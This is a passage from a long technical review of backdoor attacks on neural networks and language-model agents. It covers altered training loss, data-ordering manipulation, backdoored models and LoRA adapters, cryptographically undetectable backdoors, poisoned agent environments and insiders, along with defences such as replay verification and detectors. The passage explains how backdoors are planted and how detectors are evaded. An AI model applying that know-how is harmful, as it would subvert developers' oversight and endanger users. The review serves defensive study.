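| ImageNet, trained from scratch | Nine-pixel pattern | Label as "hen" | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | One pixel | Label as "hen" | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | A toy in the scene | Label as "hen" | 69.1% → 68.7% | 0% → 99% |
| Counting faces in a photo | One pixel | Identify four chosen people | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
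| Rating film reviews | A director's name | Rate as positive | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

Clean accuracy gives none of these models away, and in the ImageNet model trained from scratch it did not change at all.

Some of the film reviews would have been rated positive without the backdoor, just as the real trucks in the yellow square example would have been classified as trucks. A clean model rated 53% of the test reviews containing the trigger as positive, so the backdoor added 45 percentage points. The trigger was the name of Ed Wood, a director famous for bad films. Like the file-path trigger, it appears in ordinary use, so any reviewer who mentions Wood sets off the backdoor.

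The face-counting attack was the least successful. It was also the least blind, because the altered code needs the identity of everyone in each training photograph to teach the model to recognise four people. It would have to read their names from the files' metadata or run its own face recogniser. That may be possible for some datasets, but it requires much more luck or preparation than pasting a pattern onto any image.

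These models were all small; the largest, for film reviews, had 82 million parameters. The combined loss isn't restricted to classifiers, but the experiments don't show how well a blind attacker could balance its terms in a large language model. The developer of such a model is also likely to have training code that differs more from the public version.

### Why clean data no longer protects the developer

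An attacker who can change the training code can backdoor a model even if the developer took every photograph itself and checked every label by hand. Searching the dataset for poisoned examples finds nothing, because there are none. The cryptographic hashes that protect web image collections don't help either, because no image has been altered.

Some in-training defences fail for a related reason. Gradient shaping, for example, limits how far any single example can move the model and adds random noise to each update. It relies on poisoned examples being rare and their influence standing out. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that it stopped ordinary poisoning of 1% of the data. But their altered code added the backdoor term to every batch, so there was no rare group to suppress. The backdoor still worked 99% of the time, and accuracy on the main task was 66.0%, the same as for a clean model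 trained with this defence.

Other defences train a detector on examples of normal and backdoored behaviour, but the developer has no backdoored examples. Training a reference model on trusted data doesn't solve this if the developer uses the same compromised library, because the reference model gets the backdoor too.

The evasion term also makes the finished model's backdoor harder to detect. An attacker who controls only the data has to find examples that happen to make the model look normal, while one who writes the loss can train the model directly to look normal to a particular detector. Against two published detectors, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's evasion terms reduced ImageNet accuracy by 0.9 and 0.3 points, and the backdoor still worked more than 99.9% of the time. A developer who collected all the data in-house might not run those detectors anyway, since their designers meant them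 for people who distrust their data or whoever trained their model.

### Attacking through the order of the data

The attacker can also leave the loss unchanged and alter only the order of the training examples. Training adjusts the weights after each batch, so the order can affect the result. Developers assume that the order is random but rarely check. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) lists several places where code could interfere with it: the operating system, the disk, the storage manager, the software that draws random samples, and the part of the training program that fetches data ahead of time. Different people may be responsible for each of these.

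The order matters because each batch changes the model that the next batch meets. Over N batches, with learning rate η, the final weights are approximately

θ_start − η Σⱼ gⱼ + η² Σⱼ Σₖ Hⱼ gₖ, with k < j

where gⱼ is the gradient of batch j and Hⱼ its matrix of second derivatives, both measured at the starting weights. The first sum is the same in any order. The double sum pairs each batch with the batches before it, so it changes when the order does. An attacker can choose an order that makes this term work against the training.

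Reordering the training data can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Shumailov and colleagues reduced accuracy from 90.5% to about 79% by rearranging whole batches. When they also chose which examples went into a batch together, it fell to between 26% and 31%. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) reports that when an attacker controlled only a short stretch at the start of training, accuracy dropped a little but the model kept learning. Neither attack creates a backdoor, and a developer would notice the larger drops at once.

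Shumailov and colleagues' backdoor attack works because the optimiser receives only the combined gradient of each batch. The attacker computes the gradient that a batch of triggered, mislabelled images would produce, then searches the real dataset for ordinary images whose combined gradient is close to it. Training on these images moves the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the poisoned batch would, even though none of them contains the trigger and all are correctly labelled.

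The attack's success depended heavily on the trigger and on whether the attacker could see the model. When the trigger was a flag-like pattern over the whole image, an attacker who could see the model reached 91% success, compared with more than 99% for ordinary poisoning. An attacker who could not see it had to train a substitute model alongside and reached 68% at best, and between 49% and 56% with smaller batches. When the trigger was nine white lines, success was at most 34% for an attacker who could see the model and 18% for one who could not. A clean model would have given the attacker's label about 10% of the time. Results also varied a lot with the label the attacker wanted, with standard deviations of 13 points for the 91% figure and 19 points for the 68% figure.

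The backdoor also required the attacker to replace batches as well as reorder them, so some examples appeared several times and others not at all. A log of how often the program used each example could therefore reveal the attack, whereas an attacker who only reorders uses each example exactly once. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) gives a further reason to doubt that order alone gives fine control. It concluded that reordering was unlikely to steer training to one particular set of weights. This doesn't rule out the attack, because many different sets of weights would contain a backdoor, which makes it an easier target.

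Shumailov and colleagues asked developers to prove where their randomness comes from. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed a way to do this. The developer computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the whole dataset and uses it to make the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one example gives a completely different order, so an attacker can't design the data and the order together. Anyone with the dataset can recompute the seed.

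The weak step is checking that the run followed this order. Choi and colleagues' statistical test can show whether the model saw an example in the right segment of training, but not where in the segment. In their main experiment a segment was 1,000 steps, or about 490 million tokens, so an attacker could rearrange many batches within it undetected unless someone reran that segment. They also say that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors, because it misses small additions to the data.

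### Blind code, sight of the run, and full control

The difference between 91% and 68% came from what the attacker could see. The term "training-code attacker" therefore covers three levels of access, and a defence that works against one level can fail against another.

An attacker who writes code blind gets one attempt, and the code has to work on data and models they don't know. They can include evasion terms only for detectors they know or can guess. The maintainer of a public library is usually in this position.

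An attacker who can see the training run can read its losses, logs or checkpoints and fix whatever isn't working. This might be a contractor who maintains the developer's training system or a member of the developer's own staff. An attacker counts as blind if no information from the run reaches them, even though their code reads every batch and the model itself. If that code can open a network connection, it could send back what it reads, and the attacker would no longer be blind. Cutting off outside connections during training would therefore be an easy way to keep a library maintainer at the weakest grade.

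Full control means that the attacker runs the training. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) study a cloud provider in this position. They test Neural Cleanse, a well-known detector that searches a finished model for unusually small changes to an image that force a particular label. When the provider used a hundredth of the normal learning rate for the poisoned data, Neural Cleanse missed half of the backdoored models. Jia and colleagues say that papers proposing defences rarely study attackers of this kind.

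### Reviewing and testing the code

Code review is the most direct check on altered code, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov accept that it could uncover their attack. In 2020 they considered manual review the only defence that open-source training libraries had. But popular libraries have thousands of modified copies, many of them private, and outsiders don't know who reviews them. Someone reviewing the loss code would also miss an attack in the storage system that changes the order of the data. Nor can review detect a cloud provider that shows the customer one program and runs another.

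Testing the value of the loss would be better than testing its shape. A developer could write a second, independent version of the loss and check that both give the same number for the same examples, within a small tolerance because results on graphics processors vary slightly. This catches code that always adds a backdoor term, but it can miss code that adds the term only later in training. To save computation, the attack on the ImageNet model trained from scratch did nothing until the loss fell below 2. An untrained model that guesses among 1,000 classes has a loss of about ln 1000, or 6.9, so a test on a fresh model would have shown the correct value. The comparison therefore has to continue during the real run. Even then it would miss an attack on data order, because the loss is still computed correctly for each batch.

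Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed a defense that uses a trusted computational graph. During training, the software records a graph of the operations that lead from the input to the loss. Computing the loss on extra, triggered examples requires another pass through the model, which adds a branch to the graph. An expert inspects and signs the correct graph once, and the training program then compares the actual graph with the signed one at every step, because a backdoor can take hold even if the code attacks only some steps.

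They built a prototype and knew of no efficient way to evade it. But they assumed that the attacker can change only the loss code, not the signed graph. Someone who maintains an entire library might also be able to change the code that compares the graphs. The check also misses code that adds triggers to images before they reach the model, or that swaps one batch for another, because neither changes the graph.

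The extra passes through the model also take time and memory, which a developer can monitor. High usage is weak evidence of an attack, because the developer has to know how much time and memory a normal run would use on the same machines, and an attacker can reduce the overhead by attacking only some batches.

### Reproducing the run

Developers can check ordinary software for tampering by building it twice from the same source and comparing the results bit for bit. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that this does not work for trained models, because two runs of the same procedure on the same machines give different weights. Graphics processors vary in how they split up long sums, and because the result of each addition is rounded, adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. These differences grow over millions of steps.

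Early replay checks therefore accepted an approximate match. In proof-of-learning, the best-known scheme, the trainer saves checkpoints and a verifier reruns some of the training between them. *SciCheck* (2026) notes that later researchers could forge records that passed this check using less computation than honest training.

Exact replay is now possible. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters and fixed the order of every sum, batch and exchange between machines. It published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, so anyone can rerun a step on an ordinary computer and compare the result bit for bit. Training took about five times as much computing time as with normal optimised software. That overhead may be shrinking. *CertiSum* (2026) gets identical results on AMD and NVIDIA processors and is often faster than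 training in the common 16-bit number format, although part of its speed comes from using 4-bit numbers.

Rerunning every training step would double the work, so most schemes rerun only a sample. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) records a compact fingerprint of the weights after each update and replays about 1% of the updates. In its largest test, on a 2-billion-parameter model, training took at most 19% longer.

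Sampling works well when the attacker tampers with many steps. If the verifier replays each step with probability p, the chance of replaying at least one of k tampered steps is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 1%, that chance is 92% for 250 tampered steps but only 5% for five. Five may be enough in some cases. Shumailov and colleagues found that most of their models picked up the backdoor after three to five manipulated batches. But these models were small, and Jia and colleagues point out that a model can forget a backdoor that later training doesn't reinforce. An attacker limited to a few tampered steps would want them near the end, so a verifier might do well to replay all of the last part of training.

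Checking suspicious training steps instead of random ones can shorten an audit, but it can also lengthen one. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) had a verifier concentrate on steps where the trainer's own records showed unusual losses or unusually large or small updates. In two settings where the trainer had used the wrong learning rate, this cut audit time by 49% and 67% compared with random sampling. When the trainer had skipped updates without leaving anything unusual in the records, the audit took 38% longer. The paper's threat model includes backdoors and manipulated randomness, but Xia, Xu and Wang did not test every attack on their list in live training runs.

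A customer without the computing power to replay any of the training can pay several providers to run the same part of it. Jia and colleagues sent the same stretch of training to 16 simulated servers, half of them malicious, and compared how the returned models behaved. Across 15 settings, they classified 239 of 240 servers correctly and wrongly flagged one honest server as malicious. Their main statistical test needed about six honest servers to stay above 95% accuracy. The method also assumes that malicious servers don't cooperate or use the same backdoor.

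Cryptographic proofs would remove the need to trust any of these parties. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a proof of training certifies that every update used the data and weights the trainer had committed to. *OVIG* (2026) describes such proofs as still computationally demanding and hard to use for routine training of large models.

All of these methods compare the run that took place with the run that the trainer declared. This comparison can catch a cloud provider that departs from its instructions, but not a library maintainer who alters the loss, because the altered loss is part of the declared program. A replay would reproduce the backdoor bit for bit, sixteen honest providers who installed the same library would all return the same backdoor, and a cryptographic proof would be valid. Liu and Sharma's certificate likewise shows that each update followed the declared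 function, whether or not that function is harmless. Exact replay does at least assure reviewers that the code they are reading is the code that trained the model.

The replay has to use different code to catch the maintainer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), written for governments checking each other's training runs, suggests dividing the training program into narrow functions and isolating each one. The verifier then replaces the developer's gradient computation with a known-correct version and checks whether the results match. This leaves little room for hidden behaviour in most of the program, so reviewers can concentrate on the few functions that stay flexible, mainly the one that computes the model's output. The same substitution would work for the loss. Replaying a step of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack with an independently written loss would give different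 weights if the backdoor term was active in that step.

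## Suppliers of models, adapters and software

Unlike a customer who pays a cloud provider to train a model, someone who downloads a finished model from a public hub usually has no training data or instructions to check it against. The supplier may have controlled every part of the training, including the loss function, and the recipient can use only post-training defences.

A supplier can also test several versions of a backdoored model against a public detector before delivery. Suppose each version has an independent 5% chance of getting past the detector. A supplier who trains 20 versions then has a 64% chance that at least one passes, and with 45 versions the chance is 90%. Training dozens of large models from scratch would be very expensive, but fine-tuning dozens of copies of somebody else's model costs far less.

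After delivery, the recipient decides which software runs the model, what further training it gets and which inputs it sees. The backdoor therefore has to work in conditions that the supplier doesn't control and can only guess at.

### Pre-trained models

In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) studied a supplier who fine-tunes an openly available model for programming, hides a backdoor in it and publishes it under a harmless description. The victims use the model in a coding agent, where a program called a harness passes it files and other context and runs the commands it requests. A trigger in something the agent reads, such as a file, makes the model request a command of the attacker's choice. The harness runs that command with the same permissions as any other, and the agent can still finish the user's task and report only on that task.

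Fine-tuning on poisoned examples made the models worse at programming, which could have deterred recipients from using them. A short round of reinforcement learning then restored most or all of the lost performance without removing the backdoor. Syros and colleagues tested two models, three harnesses and three malicious actions, and the highest attack success rate was 96.2%. Some backdoored models scored higher on standard benchmarks than the clean baseline, so a recipient who chooses by benchmark score might prefer them.

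The attack hardly worked unless the training examples also taught the model to mention the trigger in its written reasoning. The agent's final reply leaves out this mention, but a recipient that logs and checks the reasoning could notice it. By then the trigger would already have appeared, and the command might already have run.

Microsoft's security researchers warned of the same risk that month in *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), which describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code. Three of the researchers also worked on *Kerkoporta*.

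Many developers train a downloaded model further before they use it, which could remove a backdoor. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three programming models. The attacker knew what kind of task the developer would train for but had none of the developer's data. A trigger comment in a program made the agent upload a file of credentials. Before the developer's training, the attack worked every time. Supervised fine-tuning on clean examples cut its success rate to between 7% and 20%, and reinforcement learning then left the rate almost unchanged.

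Some backdoors survive fine-tuning better than others. One step of clean training with learning rate η changes the backdoor's loss to approximately

L_b(θ − η g_c) ≈ L_b(θ) − η g_b · g_c

where g_b is the gradient of the backdoor's loss and g_c the gradient of the loss on the developer's clean data. A backdoor should last longer if its loss starts very low, or if the two gradients don't point in opposite directions. Zhan and colleagues trained their backdoored models a little more before delivery to improve both. In the table, the first figure in each pair is attack success after the developer's fine-tuning and the second is attack success after reinforcement learning.

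| Parameters in the model | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor prepared for further training |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% → 7% | 21% → 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% → 20% | 74% → 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% → 8% | 37% → 36% |

Even the low success rates are a concern if the agent encounters the trigger often. At 8% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 57%.

However, the backdoor made the largest model much worse at programming. The clean original solved 33.7% of 300 programming problems, while the version with the ordinary backdoor solved 6.7% and the prepared version 5.3%. A recipient who ran this benchmark on the clean and backdoored versions would be unlikely to choose a backdoored one. The clean versions of the two smaller models solved none of the problems, so their scores could not fall. Syros and colleagues repaired such damage, but with a different method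 and different triggers, and nobody has yet combined a full repair with this kind of preparation.

A supplier can also plant a backdoor without any training. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on Lazarus, a technique for editing a model's stored weights directly. The researchers changed fewer than ten rarely active neurons so that they detect a trigger and force the model to output a command. In one example, a change of date triggered the backdoor during a routine task. Direct edits are therefore more flexible than Guo, Tondi and Barni supposed. Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus.

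According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), advanced AI agents can find such edits when asked to inspect the weights. But Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a Microsoft researcher whom Pogorelec quotes, says that reliable detection requires a comparison with the original weights. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas such an edit makes large changes to a few of them. The comparison works best when the recipient expects an exact copy of a known model, because then any difference is suspicious. It helps much less against a backdoor that the supplier plants by fine-tuning, like the one in *Kerkoporta*, because the recipient already expects broad changes. If the supplier trained the model from scratch, there is no original to compare it with.

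Testing the model's behaviour is not an easy substitute, because the recipient doesn't know the trigger. Safety training may not remove the backdoor. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites an experiment by Anthropic, an AI company, in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors.

### LoRA adapters

Many suppliers publish only a small change to a model that the recipient already has. The usual method is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation. It freezes each weight matrix W of the base model and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the adapted model uses

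W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If the rank is 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, and together they contain about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many. Public hubs host hundreds of thousands of these adapters.

The supplier of an adapter controls its training data, loss and settings, and can test the result before release, but can't alter the base model. The recipient gets the base model separately and can check its hash. Recipients of an adapter have an advantage over recipients of a whole model, because the adapter is the exact difference between the original weights and the new ones, but they still don't know the training data or the trigger.

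A small adapter is large enough to hold a backdoor. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters that turn a small language model into a filter, which labels each prompt as harmless or as a prompt injection (text that tries to hijack an AI system with its own instructions). The trigger was a citation of a particular internet standard (an RFC), and it made the filter label injections harmless. With 10 poisoned examples added to 546 clean ones, the attack succeeded 1.7% of the time. With 20 it succeeded about 73% of the time, and with 25 it always succeeded. Clean accuracy with 25 was 95.7%, the same as with none. A larger base model, with 7 billion parameters, learned the backdoor from fewer examples and reached 58% success with five. All of these attacks used poisoned data alone, so a supplier who also changed the training loss might do better.

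Lelle tried two ways to detect the backdoor. The first runs the adapter on prompts with many different prefixes and looks for prefixes that change its answers. The second computes statistics from the weights without running the model. The weight statistic separated clean adapters from poisoned ones perfectly on the small model, but scored 0.65 on the 7-billion-parameter model, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

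The prefix test worked on the larger model without adjustment, but its accuracy depends on the prefixes chosen. It separated the adapters perfectly when some prefixes resembled the trigger. When none did, it caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters with no false alarms. A defender can't fix this by testing citations in general, because the small model responded to nearly any RFC citation but only 17% of the time to similar citations of other standards. An adapter for a different base model responded to the word "per" in front of the standard, not to the standard itself. Lelle also calibrated both detectors on adapters whose maker had not tried to evade detection.

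### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

A better detector will not always help. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. Undetectable means that for every efficient test T, the difference

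|Pr[T accepts a clean model] − Pr[T accepts a backdoored model]|

is negligible, so running the test is hardly better than tossing a coin. The proof assumes that the attacker runs the training, and that certain problems in cryptography are as hard as cryptographers believe.

The result comes in two strengths, depending on what the tester can see. Black-box undetectability assumes that the tester can only send the model inputs and read its answers. Goldwasser and colleagues use digital signatures to add a backdoor of this sort to any kind of model. The model behaves normally unless the input carries a valid signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. To find a triggering input without the key, a tester would have to forge a signature. But someone who could read the model's internals might find the part that checks signatures.

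With white-box undetectability, a tester who has every weight and the training data still can't tell the backdoored model from the clean one. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for random Fourier features, an older and much simpler method than a deep neural network, and gave a preliminary version for networks with one hidden layer. For a large language model, their theorems give only the black-box guarantee.

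The white-box backdoor hides in the random numbers that the method needs. As Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, explain, the trainer draws a random matrix G and a random vector b, turns each input x into the features

Φ(x) = cos(2π(Gx + b))

and then trains only a list of weights w. The classifier's answer is the sign of w · Φ(x). A malicious trainer picks a secret vector k and draws the rows g of G so that each looks like ordinary Gaussian noise, but g · k is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts the angle inside every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(z + π) = −cos z, every feature changes sign, and so does the classifier's answer. Nothing in the model checks for a trigger, so there is no suspicious component to find.

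Anyone who knows the hidden direction k can see the pattern by multiplying k with the rows of G. Without k, the tester has to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors, which means telling ordinary Gaussian vectors from vectors that bunch into evenly spaced layers along a hidden direction. An efficient solution would solve certain lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. The guarantee fails if that belief is wrong. The attack also requires inputs to which someone can add an arbitrary vector, which makes sense for sensor readings but not for plain text.

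The 2022 paper came without code, and Collins and colleagues tested whether ordinary scientific software could build the backdoor. In their main test, each input had 64 numbers, the model had 1,200 features, and the secret vector had 10 nonzero entries. The backdoored model's clean accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 68.4% for a clean model. Adding the secret vector changed 86.9% of the answers, or more than 99% with stricter settings. A random vector changed about 49%, so this classifier was fragile in any case, and the secret vector roughly doubled the effect.

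They then ran three checks on the random matrix and three on the models' answers, and found no significant difference between the backdoored model and a clean one. This is weak evidence that the backdoor is undetectable. They repeated the tests on two clean models and again found no difference, which shows that the tests don't raise false alarms but not that they can detect any backdoor. Comparing a clean model with a crudely backdoored one would have checked this. They also did not try a tester who chooses each question based on earlier answers, and they warn that their models may be too small for the mathematical guarantee to be meaningful. The implementation does show that planting such a backdoor requires no special cryptographic software.

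A recipient may be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest randomised smoothing, which adds noise to the inputs while the model is in use so that a precisely chosen shift no longer works. Collins and colleagues did not test this, or whether the backdoor survives further training. Another option is to stop the supplier from choosing the random numbers. If the supplier had to generate G from a hash of the dataset, as in the scheme of Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, a recipient with the data could regenerate G and check that it matched. The supplier could then not insert the hidden pattern, but would have to agree to train this way and hand over the data.

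### Datasets and poisoned environments

A dataset supplier can change only data, but is in a much better position than an anonymous contributor to the web. The supplier chooses every example and label, knows exactly what the recipient will get, and can train a trial model on it. The recipient also has an advantage over someone who receives a finished model, because they can inspect the data and have not yet trained the model.

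Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, compared poisoning a dataset with two other ways of backdooring the same kind of agent. They used two benchmarks, τ-Bench, in which the agent serves customers with software tools, and WebArena, in which it carries out tasks on websites. When the trigger appeared, the backdoored agent would send confidential information about the user or the task to the attacker's server.

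The first attacker that Boisvert and colleagues describe sells or gives away a dataset of recorded agent sessions, some of them poisoned. The second supplies a backdoored model, which the developer then fine-tunes on clean data. The third, in an attack they call environment poisoning, controls only a web page or a software tool. Developers often have a strong "teacher" model work through tasks and then train a cheaper model on the recordings. The attacker hides instructions in the page or in the tool's output, the teacher follows them, and the recording enters the training set.

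| Way in | Benchmark | Poison | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | τ-Bench | 100 examples, added to 4,000 clean ones | 97.1% |
| Dataset | WebArena | 454 examples, 1% of the data | 99.1% |
| Backdoored model | τ-Bench | Half of the attacker's training data, then up to 5,000 clean examples | Over 90% |
| Backdoored model | WebArena | A quarter of the attacker's training data, then thousands of clean examples | 100% |
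| Environment | τ-Bench | 200 examples, 5% of the data | 100% |
| Environment | WebArena | 1,242 examples, 2.3% of the data | 91.7% |

The table shows that all three routes of attack can work, and that an attacker who controls a single tool or a set of web pages can do about as well as one who writes the dataset. It doesn't show which route is the most dangerous, because the doses differ so much.

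On τ-Bench, the attack succeeded 0% of the time with 40 poisoned examples, 1% with 80 and 97% with 100. A filter that removed a quarter of those 100 would therefore have stopped the attack, at least until the attacker supplied more. But poisoned examples are hard to detect. Boisvert and colleagues ran the data through four guardrail models that other developers had trained to flag harmful content. None flagged more than 8% of the examples in the poisoned datasets, and the one that flagged the most on τ-Bench also flagged half of the clean data there.

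Environment poisoning was easier to spot on WebArena because the recordings contained the hidden instructions. One guardrail model flagged 69.3% of the poisoned recordings with no false alarms. That would leave about 380 poisoned examples, which Boisvert and colleagues consider enough, since 225 had some effect when they poisoned the dataset directly. But "some effect" could mean a very low success rate, and the smallest number of poisoned examples for which they report a high rate was 454, so the filter may have been more useful than they suggest.

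The hidden instructions also served as the trigger, so the attack may be simply a prompt injection rather than a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues measured how often the agents followed the same instructions without the poisoned training. The agents followed them 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena, compared with 100% and 91.7% after the poisoned training. The poisoning therefore made the agents much more likely to follow the instructions, but on WebArena they often did so without it.

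The results for the backdoored model conflict with those of Zhan and colleagues, who found that clean fine-tuning removed most of a backdoor. Unrelated clean data can't fully explain the conflict. On τ-Bench, only 70 of the clean examples came from the agent's task and the rest were general exercises in using tools, but on WebArena the developer used a clean version of the dataset the attacker had poisoned, and the backdoor still worked every time. The two groups also used different tasks, triggers and amounts of training, any of which could matter. Their results on reinforcement learning agree. When Boisvert and colleagues rewarded a poisoned model only for finishing clean tasks, its performance rose by about ten points and attack success stayed above 99%. The trigger never appeared in those tasks, so the training never penalised the backdoor behaviour.

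Boisvert and colleagues also tested Watch the Weights, a detector for finished models. It compares a fine-tuned model with its base, finds the main directions in which the weights have changed, and flags inputs that activate those directions unusually strongly. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of the harmless τ-Bench tasks and all of the harmless WebArena ones. The detector needs examples of normal use to set its threshold, and the examples they gave it, which a real recipient might well have used, were too different from the agent's actual tasks.

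### Libraries and code that comes with a model

A recipient who has vetted the model and the data still depends on other people's software. Someone who controls a training library can add a backdoor through the loss, as in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack. Some models also come with their own code. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack in which such code searches the recipient's private data for passwords and similar secrets during fine-tuning, then trains the model to reveal them in response to a trigger. The model's supplier is in effect a training-code attacker whose code runs on the recipient's own machines. Inspecting the downloaded weights before training would find nothing, since they need not contain anything malicious.

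Outsiders can also take over software that honest people maintain. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists the usual methods: packages whose names resemble popular ones, stolen maintainer accounts, and malicious updates to legitimate packages. Attackers have succeeded against machine-learning software several times.

In December 2022, an attacker uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, had a component of the same name in its own index. For several days, people who installed PyTorch's daily test version on Linux got the malicious package instead. It collected files and login keys from their computers and sent them to the attacker. PyTorch's stable releases were unaffected.

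In December 2024, attackers exploited the automated build process of Ultralytics, a popular library for training models that recognise objects in images, to insert a cryptocurrency miner into several official releases. The malicious code was in the packages users installed but not in the public source code, so a reviewer who read only the source would have missed it.

The most recent case is from October 2026. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a compromised release of LiteLLM, a library that lets programs use language models from many companies. The release stole credentials and loaded further code from a remote source. LiteLLM is not a training library, but the attackers used Python's startup hooks, which run whenever Python starts. If a developer had installed LiteLLM alongside a training program, the attackers' code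 could have run every time training began.

The attackers in these three cases stole files and credentials or mined cryptocurrency. No one has reported that they planted a backdoor in a model. Some coverage can be misread because security researchers also use "backdoor" to mean a hidden way to log in to a computer. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026), for example, describes a fake code-editor extension that gave attackers lasting remote access to the victim's machine.

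The cases are still good evidence that attackers can get the access they would need. Code that can read a developer's login keys can usually also change the files of a training library on the same machine. Thieves may have preferred the keys because they are useful at once, whereas a model backdoor is useful only if the developer releases the model and someone presents the trigger. Somebody may also have planted a model backdoor this way without anyone noticing, since few developers check for one.

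Attackers can also use stolen credentials to reach the model itself. Microsoft's researchers note that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system would be enough to edit a model's weights with a technique like Lazarus. A company that trains its own models on its own data is also exposed, because an outsider with an employee's credentials can change anything that employee can.

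## Insiders at AI developers

An employee already knows much of what an outsider with a stolen login would have to work out, including what to change and who would notice. Employees can often read the developer's private post-training data, and they may know which filters the data passes through and which detectors their colleagues will run on the finished model. An employee may also be able to test a backdoored model against those detectors, whereas a supplier can test one only against published detectors.

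Some employees can also watch a training run and adjust a backdoor that isn't taking hold. Repeated attempts take little compute on small trial models, although the developer may do the full-size run only once. But colleagues may review the employee's changes, the developer's systems may record who made them, and an employee is much easier to identify and prosecute than an anonymous contributor to the web.

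### Four kinds of insider

Data contractors, often working through an outside firm, write example answers or rate a model's answers. They usually see their own instructions and examples but not the filters or the trained model. A malicious contractor is a data-only attacker, with the advantage that their work goes straight into the private post-training data.

A training engineer can change the data, code and settings, and watch the results. Colleagues may read the code, so a malicious change has to look like ordinary work.

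An infrastructure administrator runs storage, computing clusters and accounts. Administrators may know little about machine learning, but they can often replace a file without code review. Some can also edit the records that would show the change.

An executive may never touch the training code, but Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. They cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as precedents for abuse of power inside companies. Volkswagen is the closest parallel to a backdoor because its cars' software recognised emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. Banerjee and Aarne also worry about junior researchers and engineers, who work directly on data and weights but attract less attention than executives.

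### Why Banerjee and Aarne put data first

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish model sabotage, which makes a model worse, from model subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Backdoors are a form of subversion. For both kinds of attack, they rank poisoned training data above direct changes to the weights.

They consider poisoning pre-training data easy to attempt but unreliable, because the attacker can't control whether the poison survives filtering or has the intended effect. Poisoning post-training data usually requires inside access, but they expect it to succeed more often because an insider can study the filters and write examples that pass them. They think developers probably vet this data less strictly, since they expect attacks from the web and may underestimate the threat from their own staff.

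Banerjee and Aarne give no figures on how strictly developers vet post-training data. People often check this data by hand, but that may not be enough. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when researchers told it how the attack worked and what behaviour to look for. They also cite research on inductive backdoors, in which neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour has to appear in the training data, because the model learns both by generalising from other examples. Simpler backdoors are easier to find because the trigger appears in the data as plain text.

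Banerjee and Aarne rank changes to the weights lower because they think such changes are easy to detect. They discuss pruning, which sets some weights to zero, and noising, which adds random numbers to the weights. An inspector can see the zeros, and noise raises the loss well above the value the developer logged at the last checkpoint.

However, both methods damage the model rather than plant a chosen backdoor. Microsoft's Lazarus technique, which changes fewer than ten neurons, is a better test of the ranking. Developers measure loss on ordinary examples that don't contain the trigger, so such a backdoor need not raise the loss. Comparing the model with the final checkpoint would still reveal an edit made after training, but an edit made during training is harder to catch because training keeps changing the weights. The low ranking therefore makes sense for a finished model with a trustworthy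 reference copy, but less so for a model still in training.

### How a model swap works

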